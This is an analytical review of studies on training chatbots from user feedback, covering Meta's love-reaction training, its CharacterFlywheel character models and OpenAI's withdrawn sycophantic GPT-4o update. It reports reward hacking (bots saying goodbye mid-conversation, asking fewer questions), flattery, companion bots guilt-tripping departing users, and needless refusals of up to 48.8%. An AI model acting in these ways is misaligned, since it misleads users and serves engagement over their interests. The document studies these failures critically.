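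Jin and colleagues could find no public collection of real conversations about reasoning problems, so they simulated the users. The simulated users only pointed out which step of a mathematical solution looked wrong. Training on rewrites of these solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The result suggests that a model can learn from someone who can spot an error but not correct it, though it is not evidence about real users.

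Jin and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments used a fixed dataset. They believe that a deployed model that kept updating from its own conversations would gain much more. Users' complaints would then be about the model's own replies. Users who knew that the model learned from corrections might offer more of them, but so might people like those who abused BlenderBot.

### Whether the feedback or the judge is at fault

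Two months before the RLHI paper, Liu and colleagues found much less value in the content of complaints. They too had a model rewrite unsatisfactory replies, both with and without the user's complaint. A reward model preferred the rewrite that used the complaint in 48% of cases when it was given the complaint, but in only 19% when it was not. In one of their training runs, a model trained on rewrites that used the complaint scored 31.8 on WildBench, while one trained on rewrites made without it scored 51.7.

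They suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. Their method also differed from RLHI in two ways, either of which might explain why RLHI did better. Their models imitated the good rewrite without learning from the bad original, and their method lacked RLHI's filter, which threw out rewrites that had made things worse.

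Complaints are also hard for software to find. Liu and colleagues labelled about a hundred conversations by hand and agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (kappa 0.70), far more than OpenAI's labellers had agreed on whether a user was satisfied. But GPT-4o-mini, given the same task on whole conversations, found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

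The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues noticed that users often praised a model for answering a request it should have refused, and some did so to encourage it to go further. A model trained to repeat whatever earned praise would also learn from these users.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback is better than such tests imply and that the automatic judges are at fault. On 1,000 real complaints, Google's Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% when it saw the complaint and 70% when it had to guess the problem. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 53% and 26%. The researchers then took the cases where only the reply that used the complaint fixed the problem, and asked a stronger Gemini model which reply was better. It chose the corrected reply in just 34% of these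 cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen.

This could explain part of Liu and colleagues' result. A judge model with no information about the sister has no basis for preferring the message that leaves out the loan. If Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right, users supply information that a model could not get by training with another model as its partner and judge.

Their evidence is weakest for real conversations, which matter most here. An AI judge also decided whether each complaint had been resolved. The judge agreed closely with human annotators when the researchers planted errors in answers to technical questions (a kappa of 0.81), but poorly on real conversations (0.24). The researchers also tested only whether models could use feedback to revise a reply. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but have not shown that it does.

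Even an accurate complaint may apply only to the person who made it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to pick out the complaints that should change the answer for everyone who makes the same request, and it selected 47.9% of them. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that she is vegan has not shown that the first recipe was bad. In the quarrel over the loan, most people would probably agree that the first draft was too stiff, but the request to leave out the loan depends on what happened between the two sisters. A developer who discards such details loses much of what users reveal about their relationships, but training on them without the context may teach the model to avoid mentioning money whenever a user writes to a sister.

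## Meta AI and the love reaction

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, which the company calls a love reaction. A heart leaves little doubt that the person was pleased, though it doesn't show why. Complaints can tell a developer what was wrong with a reply, but software often misreads them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a language model to earn more love reactions and then tested it on the public.

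They used hearts because paid annotators, the usual alternative, judge replies by guidelines that researchers wrote. A model trained on those judgements may not give ordinary users what they want.

### Choosing the signal

The team used the love reaction instead of thumbs ratings, the mood of the user's next message or a return visit the next day. They wanted a signal that was clearly positive, common enough to collect in bulk and related to long-term satisfaction. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of messages, but Meta's service is large enough for that to produce a lot of data. Han and colleagues admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

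To check the link with long-term satisfaction, the researchers compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how many prompts each person had sent and how often they had generated images. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

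This comparison is observational, so people who were already keen on the chatbot may have given more hearts. The association is also weak for increases of a realistic size. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate of hearts, and the biggest increase Meta achieved was 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, an increase of that size would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

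### Predicting a heart

The team's reward model, P[Love], estimates the probability that a reply will get a heart, given the conversation so far. It is a small Llama model with a new final layer that returns a single number. Each of its million training examples contained a reply, the prompt before it, up to ten turns of history and a label, y, which was 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 otherwise. At the natural rate only about 1,000 of the million would have had hearts, so the team oversampled them until they made up a tenth of the data. If p is the model's estimate for an example, training reduces the penalty

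−y log(p) − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which is largest when the model is confident and wrong.

Because of the oversampling, P[Love]'s estimates are too high. For replies from the chatbot before any training on hearts, the average estimate was 2.2%, while the real rate was about 0.1%. But a reward model only has to rank replies, and P[Love] scored a reply with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time.

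That figure somewhat overstates how well P[Love] judges replies. The two replies usually came from different conversations, and hearts are more common in some kinds of chat, such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. P[Love] could therefore score well by recognising the kind of chat, whereas reinforcement learning requires it to pick the better of several replies to the same prompt.

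The researchers tested this on a public set of paired replies from Anthropic. They kept one randomly chosen reply from each pair and trained a reward model on these single replies. It picked the better reply of a pair only 3% less accurately than a model trained on whole pairs. This is reassuring about the method but less so about Meta's data, because deleting replies at random ensures that the prompt contains no clue to the label, while in Meta's logs the user's last message is often a strong clue. Someone who has just typed "thank you so much" is probably more likely to leave a heart, whatever the bot replies.

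P[Love] also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely like being refused. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped. P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so the team expected it to be useful only for tone or style.

### Three versions on trial

The team began with a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. For each training prompt, the model wrote four replies and a reward model chose the best. Training then made replies like that one more likely, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Chai had also picked the best of four replies, but without changing the weights. Meta's training run took one to two days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

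Training used three reward models, each with its own prompts. One scored helpfulness on instructions and reasoning problems, one scored safety on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and P[Love] scored replies to prompts from real use. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while P[Love] had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. These weights set how much each objective counted in training overall. They did not combine three scores for the same reply, so a reply could earn a high P[Love] score without also being scored for helpfulness.

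Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table's figures for hearts come from this live test, while those for helpfulness and unsafe replies come from tests on fixed prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Lift in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
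| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report a 4% loss of helpfulness for the moderate version and a 16% loss for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. The differences between scores are more informative because the helpfulness model learned from pairs of replies using the preference formula given earlier. If the published scores are on that model's own scale, the aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which means a judge would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is about 52%.

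The summary of results says the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". This fairly describes the moderate version's helpfulness, but not the aggressive version's. Both versions also gave more unsafe replies than the baseline, although they wrongly refused slightly fewer harmless requests.

### How many prompts the test needed

In a million prompts, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. To decide whether such gaps could be luck, a company needs to know how large a test must be. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

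n = 2 p̄(1 − p̄)(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here n is the number of observations in each group, p̄ is the average of the two rates, and δ is the difference between them. z₁ depends on the false positive rate the company will accept, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. z₂ depends on power, the chance of detecting an effect that is there, and is 0.84 for 80%.

Suppose Meta wants to detect a 10% lift on a base rate of 0.1%. The rates are then 0.0010 and 0.0011, so p̄ is 0.00105 and δ is 0.0001:

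n = 2 × 0.00105 × 0.99895 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.0001² ≈ 1.65 million

The test would need about 1.65 million prompts per group to reliably detect a 10% lift. With one million, it would detect a lift of that size only about 59% of the time. Detecting a 28% lift would take about 230,000 prompts per group, because the number required falls with the square of the lift.

The published results fit this. For the aggressive version, the 95% confidence interval for the lift runs from about 19% to 37%. For the moderate version, it runs from less than 1% to 19%, and the p-value of 0.034 is only just below the 5% threshold.

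Even these intervals may be too narrow. Meta randomised users but analysed their prompts as if each were an independent trial. Prompts from the same person are correlated, since some people leave hearts freely and others never do, so a thousand prompts from a hundred people contain less information than a thousand prompts from a thousand people.

Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which everyone sends the same number of prompts, m. The true variance is then larger than the naive one by a factor of

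1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how alike one person's prompts are in their results, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' to 1 for identical. If users sent ten prompts each, a ρ of just 0.02 would be enough to make the moderate version's lift non-significant. The aggressive version's lift would survive until ρ reached almost 0.9. At a hundred prompts each, though, a ρ of about 0.08 would be enough to undo that result as well.

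Deng and colleagues call the assumption of equal numbers unrealistic and recommend estimating the variance from each user's totals instead. Zhou and colleagues at Apple simulated tests that were planned as if their observations were independent. With an average of five sessions per user, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them 11% of the time, and with twenty sessions, 26% of the time. One real experiment needed four weeks rather than the one week calculated with the standard formula.

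The 28% lift is probably real, but the 9.7% lift is uncertain. This is awkward for Meta because the 9.7% lift came from the moderate version, which the researchers thought struck a healthy balance.

### Why the model learned to say goodbye

The aggressive version began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them well and said goodbye almost every time. In another conversation, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

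People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, when they have what they came for. The bot's last message is frequently a farewell, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Most of those users were presumably pleased with what came before the farewell. P[Love] could not separate the effect of the farewell from that of the earlier conversation, because nobody had randomly added goodbyes to some replies and not others. It correctly learned that farewells predict hearts, and reinforcement learning then trained the bot to say goodbye in conversations that weren't over.

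Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A question such as "How can I help you further?" keeps the conversation going, and users tend to send hearts when it ends. A user who has been asked something is also more likely to type an answer than to press and hold the message to react. In one example, a user said the day was going badly. The baseline offered to talk and ended by asking what was on the user's mind. The reply with the higher P[Love] score made the same offer, but added that tough times are temporary and ended with a list of resources.

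The researchers report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version seems to show it too. Its rate of "bye" had nearly tripled, and the example in which the model answers a greeting with a farewell comes from a set comparing the moderate version with the baseline.

The word "bye" can explain only a little of the gain. Even if adding it really doubled a message's chance of a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would lift the overall rate by only about 2%. The other 26 points must have come from other changes, which could include more farewells without the word, such as "take care".

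Shorter conversations could account for more of the lift, because the published figure is for hearts per prompt, not hearts per user. Suppose that 1,000 conversations of ten replies each produce a total of ten hearts, a rate of 0.1%. If the bot ends each conversation after eight replies and still gets ten hearts, the rate rises to 0.125%, a 25% lift with no extra hearts. The real shortening was probably smaller, but the number of prompts and hearts per user would have shown how much it contributed.

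The bot may also have received easier prompts. *When Both Sides Adapt* warns that easier prompts can raise a score without better replies. The paper also gives an invented example of the opposite, in which a model scores 81% to its rival's 87% despite being at least as good on every kind of email, because its excellent first drafts encourage users to bring it harder requests. A bot that says goodbye early could instead avoid the difficult questions that come later in a conversation.

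Training on a different reward would have caused other problems. Chai's label for conversation length, for example, would reward a bot for avoiding goodbyes. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers sent farewell messages to chatbots on six apps and sorted the 1,200 replies. Some chatbots ignored the goodbye, and others implied that they would be hurt if the user left. The study doesn't establish that training caused this behaviour, but it is what one would expect from rewarding time spent in the app.

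To stop the farewells, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. The helpfulness model should give a goodbye a high score at the natural end of a conversation and a low score in answer to a greeting. The researchers left this for future work and meanwhile limited the weight on hearts. A later Meta system, described in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), likewise gives a secondary role to rewards based on user behaviour, because the data remain noisy even after heavy filtering.

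### Forecasting reactions before release

P[Love] was also useful for forecasting the results of live tests. The team took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, scored each one's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with the changes in the rate of love reactions that Meta had seen in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end would be good. A company with such a forecast can reject a bad version without trying it on users.

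This result is encouraging for the argument that social domains are not short of data. It suggests that a reward model built from old conversations can replace some live trials, and Meta could check the model's forecasts against real users.

However, none of those ten versions had been directly trained to get hearts. A forecast can be accurate for ordinary models and fail for one that has learned to exploit its mistakes. Here it was still fairly accurate. The average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, while hearts in live tests rose by 9.7% and 28%. But the score didn't reveal the problem with the goodbyes, because P[Love] scored them highly. The researchers therefore recommend using it alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety.

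They found similarly high correlations for several other signals, but warn that retention can be much harder to model. A user gives a heart to a single reply, within moments of receiving it. Whether they are still using the app two weeks later depends on every reply they received, as well as their job, their friends and any rival products they tried. Any one reply affects retention so little that a reward model has almost no signal to learn from. Most outcomes that matter in social life, such as whether two sisters are still speaking at Christmas, are hard to model for the same reason.

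### A more cheerful manner

When the researchers read the replies, they mainly noticed a more positive, "bubbly" tone, with more exclamation marks. A separate sentiment classifier confirmed the change in tone. Average reply length hardly changed, so the model had not simply learned to write more.

Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. Kindness may be a large part of what people want in these conversations, so the improvement could be genuine. P[Love] also gave a high score to a pep talk in street slang that urged the user to leave "the thug life" behind, which suggests that it can reward encouragement in a user's own style, and not only cheerfulness. But this is a single example, and Meta published no test of whether the new versions matched their tone to the user better than the old one did.

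The team also did not test whether the model had become better at understanding a conflict or giving advice about it. Training on love reactions led the model to ask fewer follow-up questions, which suggests that it might have become worse. Many of the missing questions were probably stock offers of further help, which few users will miss. But a woman who wants to make up with her sister needs an adviser who asks what the quarrel was about.

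## Meta's AI characters, retrained fifteen times

The trial of love reactions covered one round of training. Another team at Meta produced fifteen versions of a chatbot between January 2024 and April 2025, training later versions partly on people's conversations with earlier ones. *CharacterFlywheel*, the paper Meta published about this work in March 2026, is the most complete public record of a company learning from people's conversations with its own chatbot.

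The chatbot plays characters that users design. Meta released AI Studio, the tool for designing them, in the United States on 29 July 2024 (Meta, 2024), and people can chat with the characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built seven versions before that date and eight after it, about three to six weeks apart. All were based on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Training seems to have started from the original Llama each time, so mainly the data accumulated from version to version.

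### One turn of the loop

Users produced far more conversation than Meta could train on. After removing anything that failed privacy or safety checks, the team converted each remaining prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and discarded prompts whose embeddings were too close together. This fits Patel's suspicion that a model learns very little from the millionth similar experience. No character could supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% had to be opening exchanges.

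Trained annotators then read a character's description and a conversation, and chose the more engaging of two replies. Sometimes they chatted with the character themselves and judged it after every turn. They also rewrote poor replies and marked needless refusals and stock phrases.

Suppose a user designs a character called Coach, a blunt retired boxer, and tells him her sister won't answer her calls. One reply begins "I'm so sorry you're going through this!" and another begins "How many times have you called? Stop. Send her one line and wait." An annotator would probably choose the second because it sounds like Coach. That choice isn't based on what happened with the sister.

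The team used these choices to train a preference model, which is a reward model that uses the earlier formula for pairs of replies. Smaller models predicted what users would do, such as send another message within ten minutes or leave a thumbs-up.

For each prompt, one of Meta's models wrote several replies and the reward model picked the best, which the team kept only if its score passed a threshold. The team fine-tuned the chatbot on these replies, then used a small amount of DPO to fix urgent safety and style problems. The last step was reinforcement learning. For later versions, this step used a method called GRPO, in which the chatbot writes a group of replies to one prompt and training makes each reply more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the others. If four replies score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the reply that scored 3 becomes more likely and the one that scored 1 becomes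 less likely.

A version that passed Meta's internal checks went to a random group of users for seven days, while a control group kept the current one. Each group usually accounted for about 10% of traffic.

### Breadth and depth

The team judged these tests by two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which people used the characters:

breadth = (1/n) × Σ (dᵢ / D)

Here n is the number of users in the group, dᵢ is the number of days on which user i was active, and D is the length of the test in days. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity among people who were active at all:

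depth = Σ Sᵢ / a

Sᵢ is the total activity of user i, for example the number of messages sent, and a is the number of users who were active at least once.

Suppose three people use the characters on seven, two and zero days of a week, and send 70, 8 and 0 messages. Breadth is 0.43 and depth is 39. If a new version annoys the second person so much that he never opens the app, breadth falls to 0.33, but depth rises by 79% to 70. Depth can therefore rise because casual users have left, so a rise is good only if breadth has not fallen.

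The researchers calculated their margins of error from each user's totals. This avoided the main statistical weakness of the love-reaction trial, which treated many prompts from one person as independent.

### Eight versions on trial

The table shows the lift of each version released after the launch over the model then in use. An asterisk marks a lift whose 95% confidence interval includes zero. The last two columns show how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old version's, first on prompts from the public and then on prompts from internal traffic. Internal traffic means conversations with Meta's contractors, researchers and content specialists.

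| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.05%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
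| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

According to the summary in *CharacterFlywheel*, seven of the eight versions improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Breadth and depth each rose in seven versions, but both rose in only six, and both gains were statistically significant in only four. The 8.8% and 19.4% gains came from different versions.

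Still, the gains are large for a product already in wide use. If every lift lasted and each version was compared with its predecessor, the gains would compound to about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. The depth figure would include about three points of version 13's gain that only made up for version 12's loss. The researchers show total engagement rising strongly over the same months, but say that model changes explain only part of the rise.

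Part of the improvement also came from pictures rather than conversation. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, equal to that version's entire gain. Version 10 began sending pictures without being asked, and the researchers call this the main source of engagement in that version. They give no breakdown for the much larger gains of versions 11, 13 and 14, so better conversation may account for most of those.

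### What fresh conversations added

To isolate the value of recent traffic, the team continued reinforcement learning on two copies of the same partly trained model, one with prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other with prompts from older versions. In a live test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other.

Each prompt here includes the conversation so far, and an earlier version of the chatbot wrote half of it. If the old Coach was long-winded and the new one is terse, users will answer them differently, and a model trained on the old conversations will learn to continue exchanges that no longer occur. This is roughly how the researchers explain the result. But people may also have used other characters and talked about other things when the older prompts were collected, and the experiment can't separate the two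 explanations. Under either one, a company's store of past conversations is less useful for training than its size suggests.

Live traffic also revealed that users who wrote in Hindi often got answers in English. The reward model made this worse because it favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. After Meta collected examples of the failure and extra preference judgements, the error rate on a hard test set fell from 75% to 1.5%.

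Needless refusals are a similar case. In the appendix, version 9 wrongly refused 48.8% of prompts from real users, compared with 19.8% of internal ones. Meta's own testers had apparently been making requests that the model was less likely to refuse. By version 15, the rate for real users had fallen to 20.4%. The figures in the main text are lower, but they also fall, from over 20% to under 5%.

### The failure of version 12

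Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on prompts from the public (70.7%) and the lowest on internal prompts (43.7%). With real users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed.

The researchers blame reward-model overfitting, in which a chatbot learns to exploit the peculiarities of its reward model. A reward model is accurate only for replies similar to the human-judged ones it was trained on. It scores some unfamiliar replies too high and others too low, and reinforcement learning steers the chatbot towards the ones scored too high. The score then keeps rising after the replies have stopped improving.

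In response, Meta decided that a new version should win less than 65% of the reward model's comparisons with the old one, and ideally about 60%. The team also now treats a wide gap between win rates on public and internal prompts as a warning.

The evidence for the 65% limit is weak. The researchers write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but their appendix puts version 14 at 68.1% on public prompts, and version 14 had the biggest gain in breadth. Version 11 reached 66.5% and raised depth by 18.2%. Two of the three versions above the limit were thus among the most successful. The gap between the win rates distinguishes version 12 far more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14, and less than 6 for every other version. Because version 12 was the only failure, any rule is partly a guess.

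The researchers also point to heavy use of emoji in version 12, but according to their appendix, emoji appeared in 16.7% of its replies, compared with 20.2% of version 10's.

A reward model that can be this wrong is a poor substitute for a live test. Across the eight versions in the table, the correlation between the win rate on public prompts and the lift in depth is only about 0.1, or about 0.5 without version 12. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual love reactions, but their versions had not been trained to earn those reactions. Meta trained its characters directly against a reward model, which makes that model's predictions less reliable. The comparison is rough because eight points give a very imprecise correlation, the reward model changed between versions, and depth is harder to predict than a reaction to a single reply.

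### Why paid annotators supplied the reward

Every round after the launch drew on users' conversations, but the main reward came from the annotators' choices. The conversations provided prompts, and A/B tests with users evaluated each finished version. The team tried models that predicted five kinds of user behaviour: continuing the conversation, a love reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It used only the predictions of continuing and thumbs-up to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning. It judged all such models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

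This matters for the claim that social domains have plenty of data. If users' reactions can't serve as the reward, a billion conversations mostly provide prompts, and how much a model can learn from them depends on how many judgements a company will pay for.

In a small study, predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up agreed closely with the preference model on which versions were better. But these predictions had biases that a chatbot could exploit once it was trained to score well on them.

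One bias comes from delayed feedback. A user planning her sister's birthday may give no reaction when the character asks what her sister enjoys, then give the finished plan a thumbs-up. A model trained on her reactions learns to associate approval with the plan but not the question, even if the question made the plan good. The researchers found that their thumbs-up models favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions.

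People tend to give a thumbs-up as they leave. This created an ending bias like the one behind Meta AI's misplaced goodbyes, leading the models to attribute those ratings to pleasantries and flattery. The researchers connect the problem with ChatGPT's sycophancy, its habit of pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

The proportion of positive reactions also varies widely by kind of conversation. Suppose that reactions are 90% positive when users ask for images and 60% positive in romantic role play, with equal numbers of reactions from each. A model that gave every image request a high score and every romance a low one, without reading the replies, would rank a liked reply above a disliked one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. As with P[Love], a respectable score like this can come from recognising the kind of chat, which doesn't help choose between replies to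 the same prompt.

The last bias, which the researchers call confounding context, is similar but occurs within a conversation. The models gave too much weight to the user's earlier mood and too little to the reply they were supposed to score.

Annotators who compare two replies to the same message avoid the problems of topic and mood, because both replies have the same context. Meta could in principle ask users to make such comparisons too, but this would interrupt their role play. The researchers regard the use of behavioural signals in reinforcement learning as an open question. They cite version 12 as one reason for avoiding it, which suggests that version 12's reward included some of these signals, though they don't say so directly.

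The annotators' influence is clearest in how well the chatbot stayed in character. Annotators mildly provoked the characters, marked replies that didn't fit the character's description, and rewrote them when necessary. By an AI judge's count, violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 7.5% in version 7, which Meta finished a week before the launch, and to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of prompts, they fell less, from about 27% to 16% over all the versions. Most of the progress on the narrower test came before the public had supplied data on a large scale.

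Annotators are an imperfect source too. When three of them judged the same pairs, they disagreed often enough to hide most of a reward model's improvement. Training raised the model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against the label of one randomly chosen annotator, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three agreed. Since Meta asked annotators which reply was more engaging, their choices are a proxy for what users enjoy, which is a proxy for what is good for them.

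### Preferences that went out of date

The annotators' judgements also lost their value quickly. In late 2024 the team collected four batches of judgements and, after each one, trained a new preference model on that batch and all earlier data. It then tested every model on every batch. The table shows accuracy on interactive data, where the annotators themselves chatted with the characters. Random guessing would score 50%.

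| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Each model did moderately well on batches it had trained on and little better than chance on later ones. The September model was 50.3% accurate on judgements collected less than four weeks later. With static data, where annotators read finished conversations, accuracy on later batches was somewhat higher, between 55.5% and 61.9%.

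People's taste in conversation can't have changed that much in a month, so the models must have learned something narrower. The researchers suggest that interactive chats are harder to predict because they shift as they go. An annotator who talks to a new version gets different replies, answers them differently and then chooses between options that didn't exist a month earlier. If the September version often repeated itself, a reward model could do well by penalising repetition, but that would help little once a later version had stopped repeating itself.

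The reward models may also have learned to recognise which chatbot wrote a reply. Meta drew many of the competing replies from a pool of models. If one of those models was generally better, a reward model could score well by identifying its style, until the pool changed. The published results don't show how much this contributed. Such a shortcut would help to explain why training on extra batches improved accuracy on old ones so little. The December model was 64.4% accurate on the September batch, compared with 60.8% for a model trained only up to September.

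Noise in the data makes all this worse. The best result in the table is only 66.9%, so accuracy could not fall far before reaching chance.

Most new versions still raised engagement. A reward model that is accurate only for replies like the current model's can guide a small improvement, but the company then has to pay for new judgements before each further one.

### Training one reply at a time

Coach's advice to send one line and wait can be judged properly only several messages or several days later, but Meta's reinforcement learning covered just one reply at a time. Meta took a fixed piece of conversation, had the chatbot write the next reply and scored it, without continuing the conversation to find out what the reply led to.

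This is single-turn optimisation, which suits jokes and sympathetic remarks because their effect is immediate. It works much less well for drawing out a shy person or letting someone calm down before offering advice, because the early steps may look unimpressive on their own. An annotator who thinks ahead can still reward a good question, but that reward doesn't depend on what the question actually leads to.

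Training on whole conversations would require someone to answer the chatbot's new replies, and the logs contain only users' answers to earlier ones. Meta would have had to either test unfinished models on live users or simulate users. The researchers trained on single turns instead, partly to avoid the complexity of simulation, and they list training over several turns among the unsolved problems.

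The chatbot also picks up old habits from the fixed conversations it trains on. In one experiment, the team removed all emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so using them could not raise the chatbot's score. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training, because the chatbot was copying and exaggerating the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Meta now cleans the training prompts as well as checking the reward model.

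### More use over one week

All the engagement figures come from seven-day tests, and a version can do well for a week because it is new. Meta could have checked this by leaving a small random group of users on version 7 for several months and comparing their activity with everyone else's, but *CharacterFlywheel* contains no such comparison. In August 2026 Meta stopped people from creating new characters or editing old ones, saying that it was concentrating on products built on Muse Spark, its newer model. Existing characters and chats remain active.

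Using the characters more may not have been good for users. Someone who sends twice as many messages to Coach may be getting useful encouragement or may be talking to it to avoid her sister, and both measures of engagement would rise either way. The researchers tracked refusals, tone and safety, but did not ask users whether they were less lonely or got on better with other people.

The question is most pressing for teenagers. In January, *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Meta was temporarily closing the characters to teenagers worldwide while it built more suitable versions. According to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*, an internal document that came to light in 2025 had permitted Meta's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with minors. Meta then barred chatbots from discussing sensitive topics with teenagers.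 People wrote the rules that permitted those conversations, and there is no evidence that training for engagement produced them. But the engagement measures, breadth and depth, don't distinguish harmful conversations from pleasant ones.

It is also unclear whether the characters gained any skill useful outside entertainment and companionship. Version 7 mostly did worse than the Llama model it came from on tests of general ability, which cover subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. It scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with Llama's 68.0%. The researchers cite published tests of empathy and social intelligence but report no scores on them. Running one of those tests on versions 1 and 15 would have taken far fewer resources than a week-long trial on a tenth of the traffic.

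## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

Meta's character team kept users' reactions out of the reward for reinforcement learning, but OpenAI included them for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI published a brief explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a fuller one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

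### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI's engineers built many candidates for the update and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. A small number of users then tried these in A/B tests. According to four employees who spoke to the Times, people preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Times gives no figure for the increase. OpenAI confirms that the users who tried the model seemed to like it, and says its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things. It doesn't mention return visits, so that detail depends on the four employees, though it fits the company's account.

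OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model in what it calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. The sources differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and worried more about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. Because its release process had no test for sycophancy, OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against good metrics, and it released HH because its metrics were good.

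OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. Complaints started at once. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI later wrote that, besides flattering users, the model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

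### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and used newer training data. It offers its explanation of how these changes produced the flattery only as an "early assessment". It thinks each change looked beneficial individually, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies and so probably made the shift larger. OpenAI did not describe the main reward signal or report results for a version trained without the ratings.

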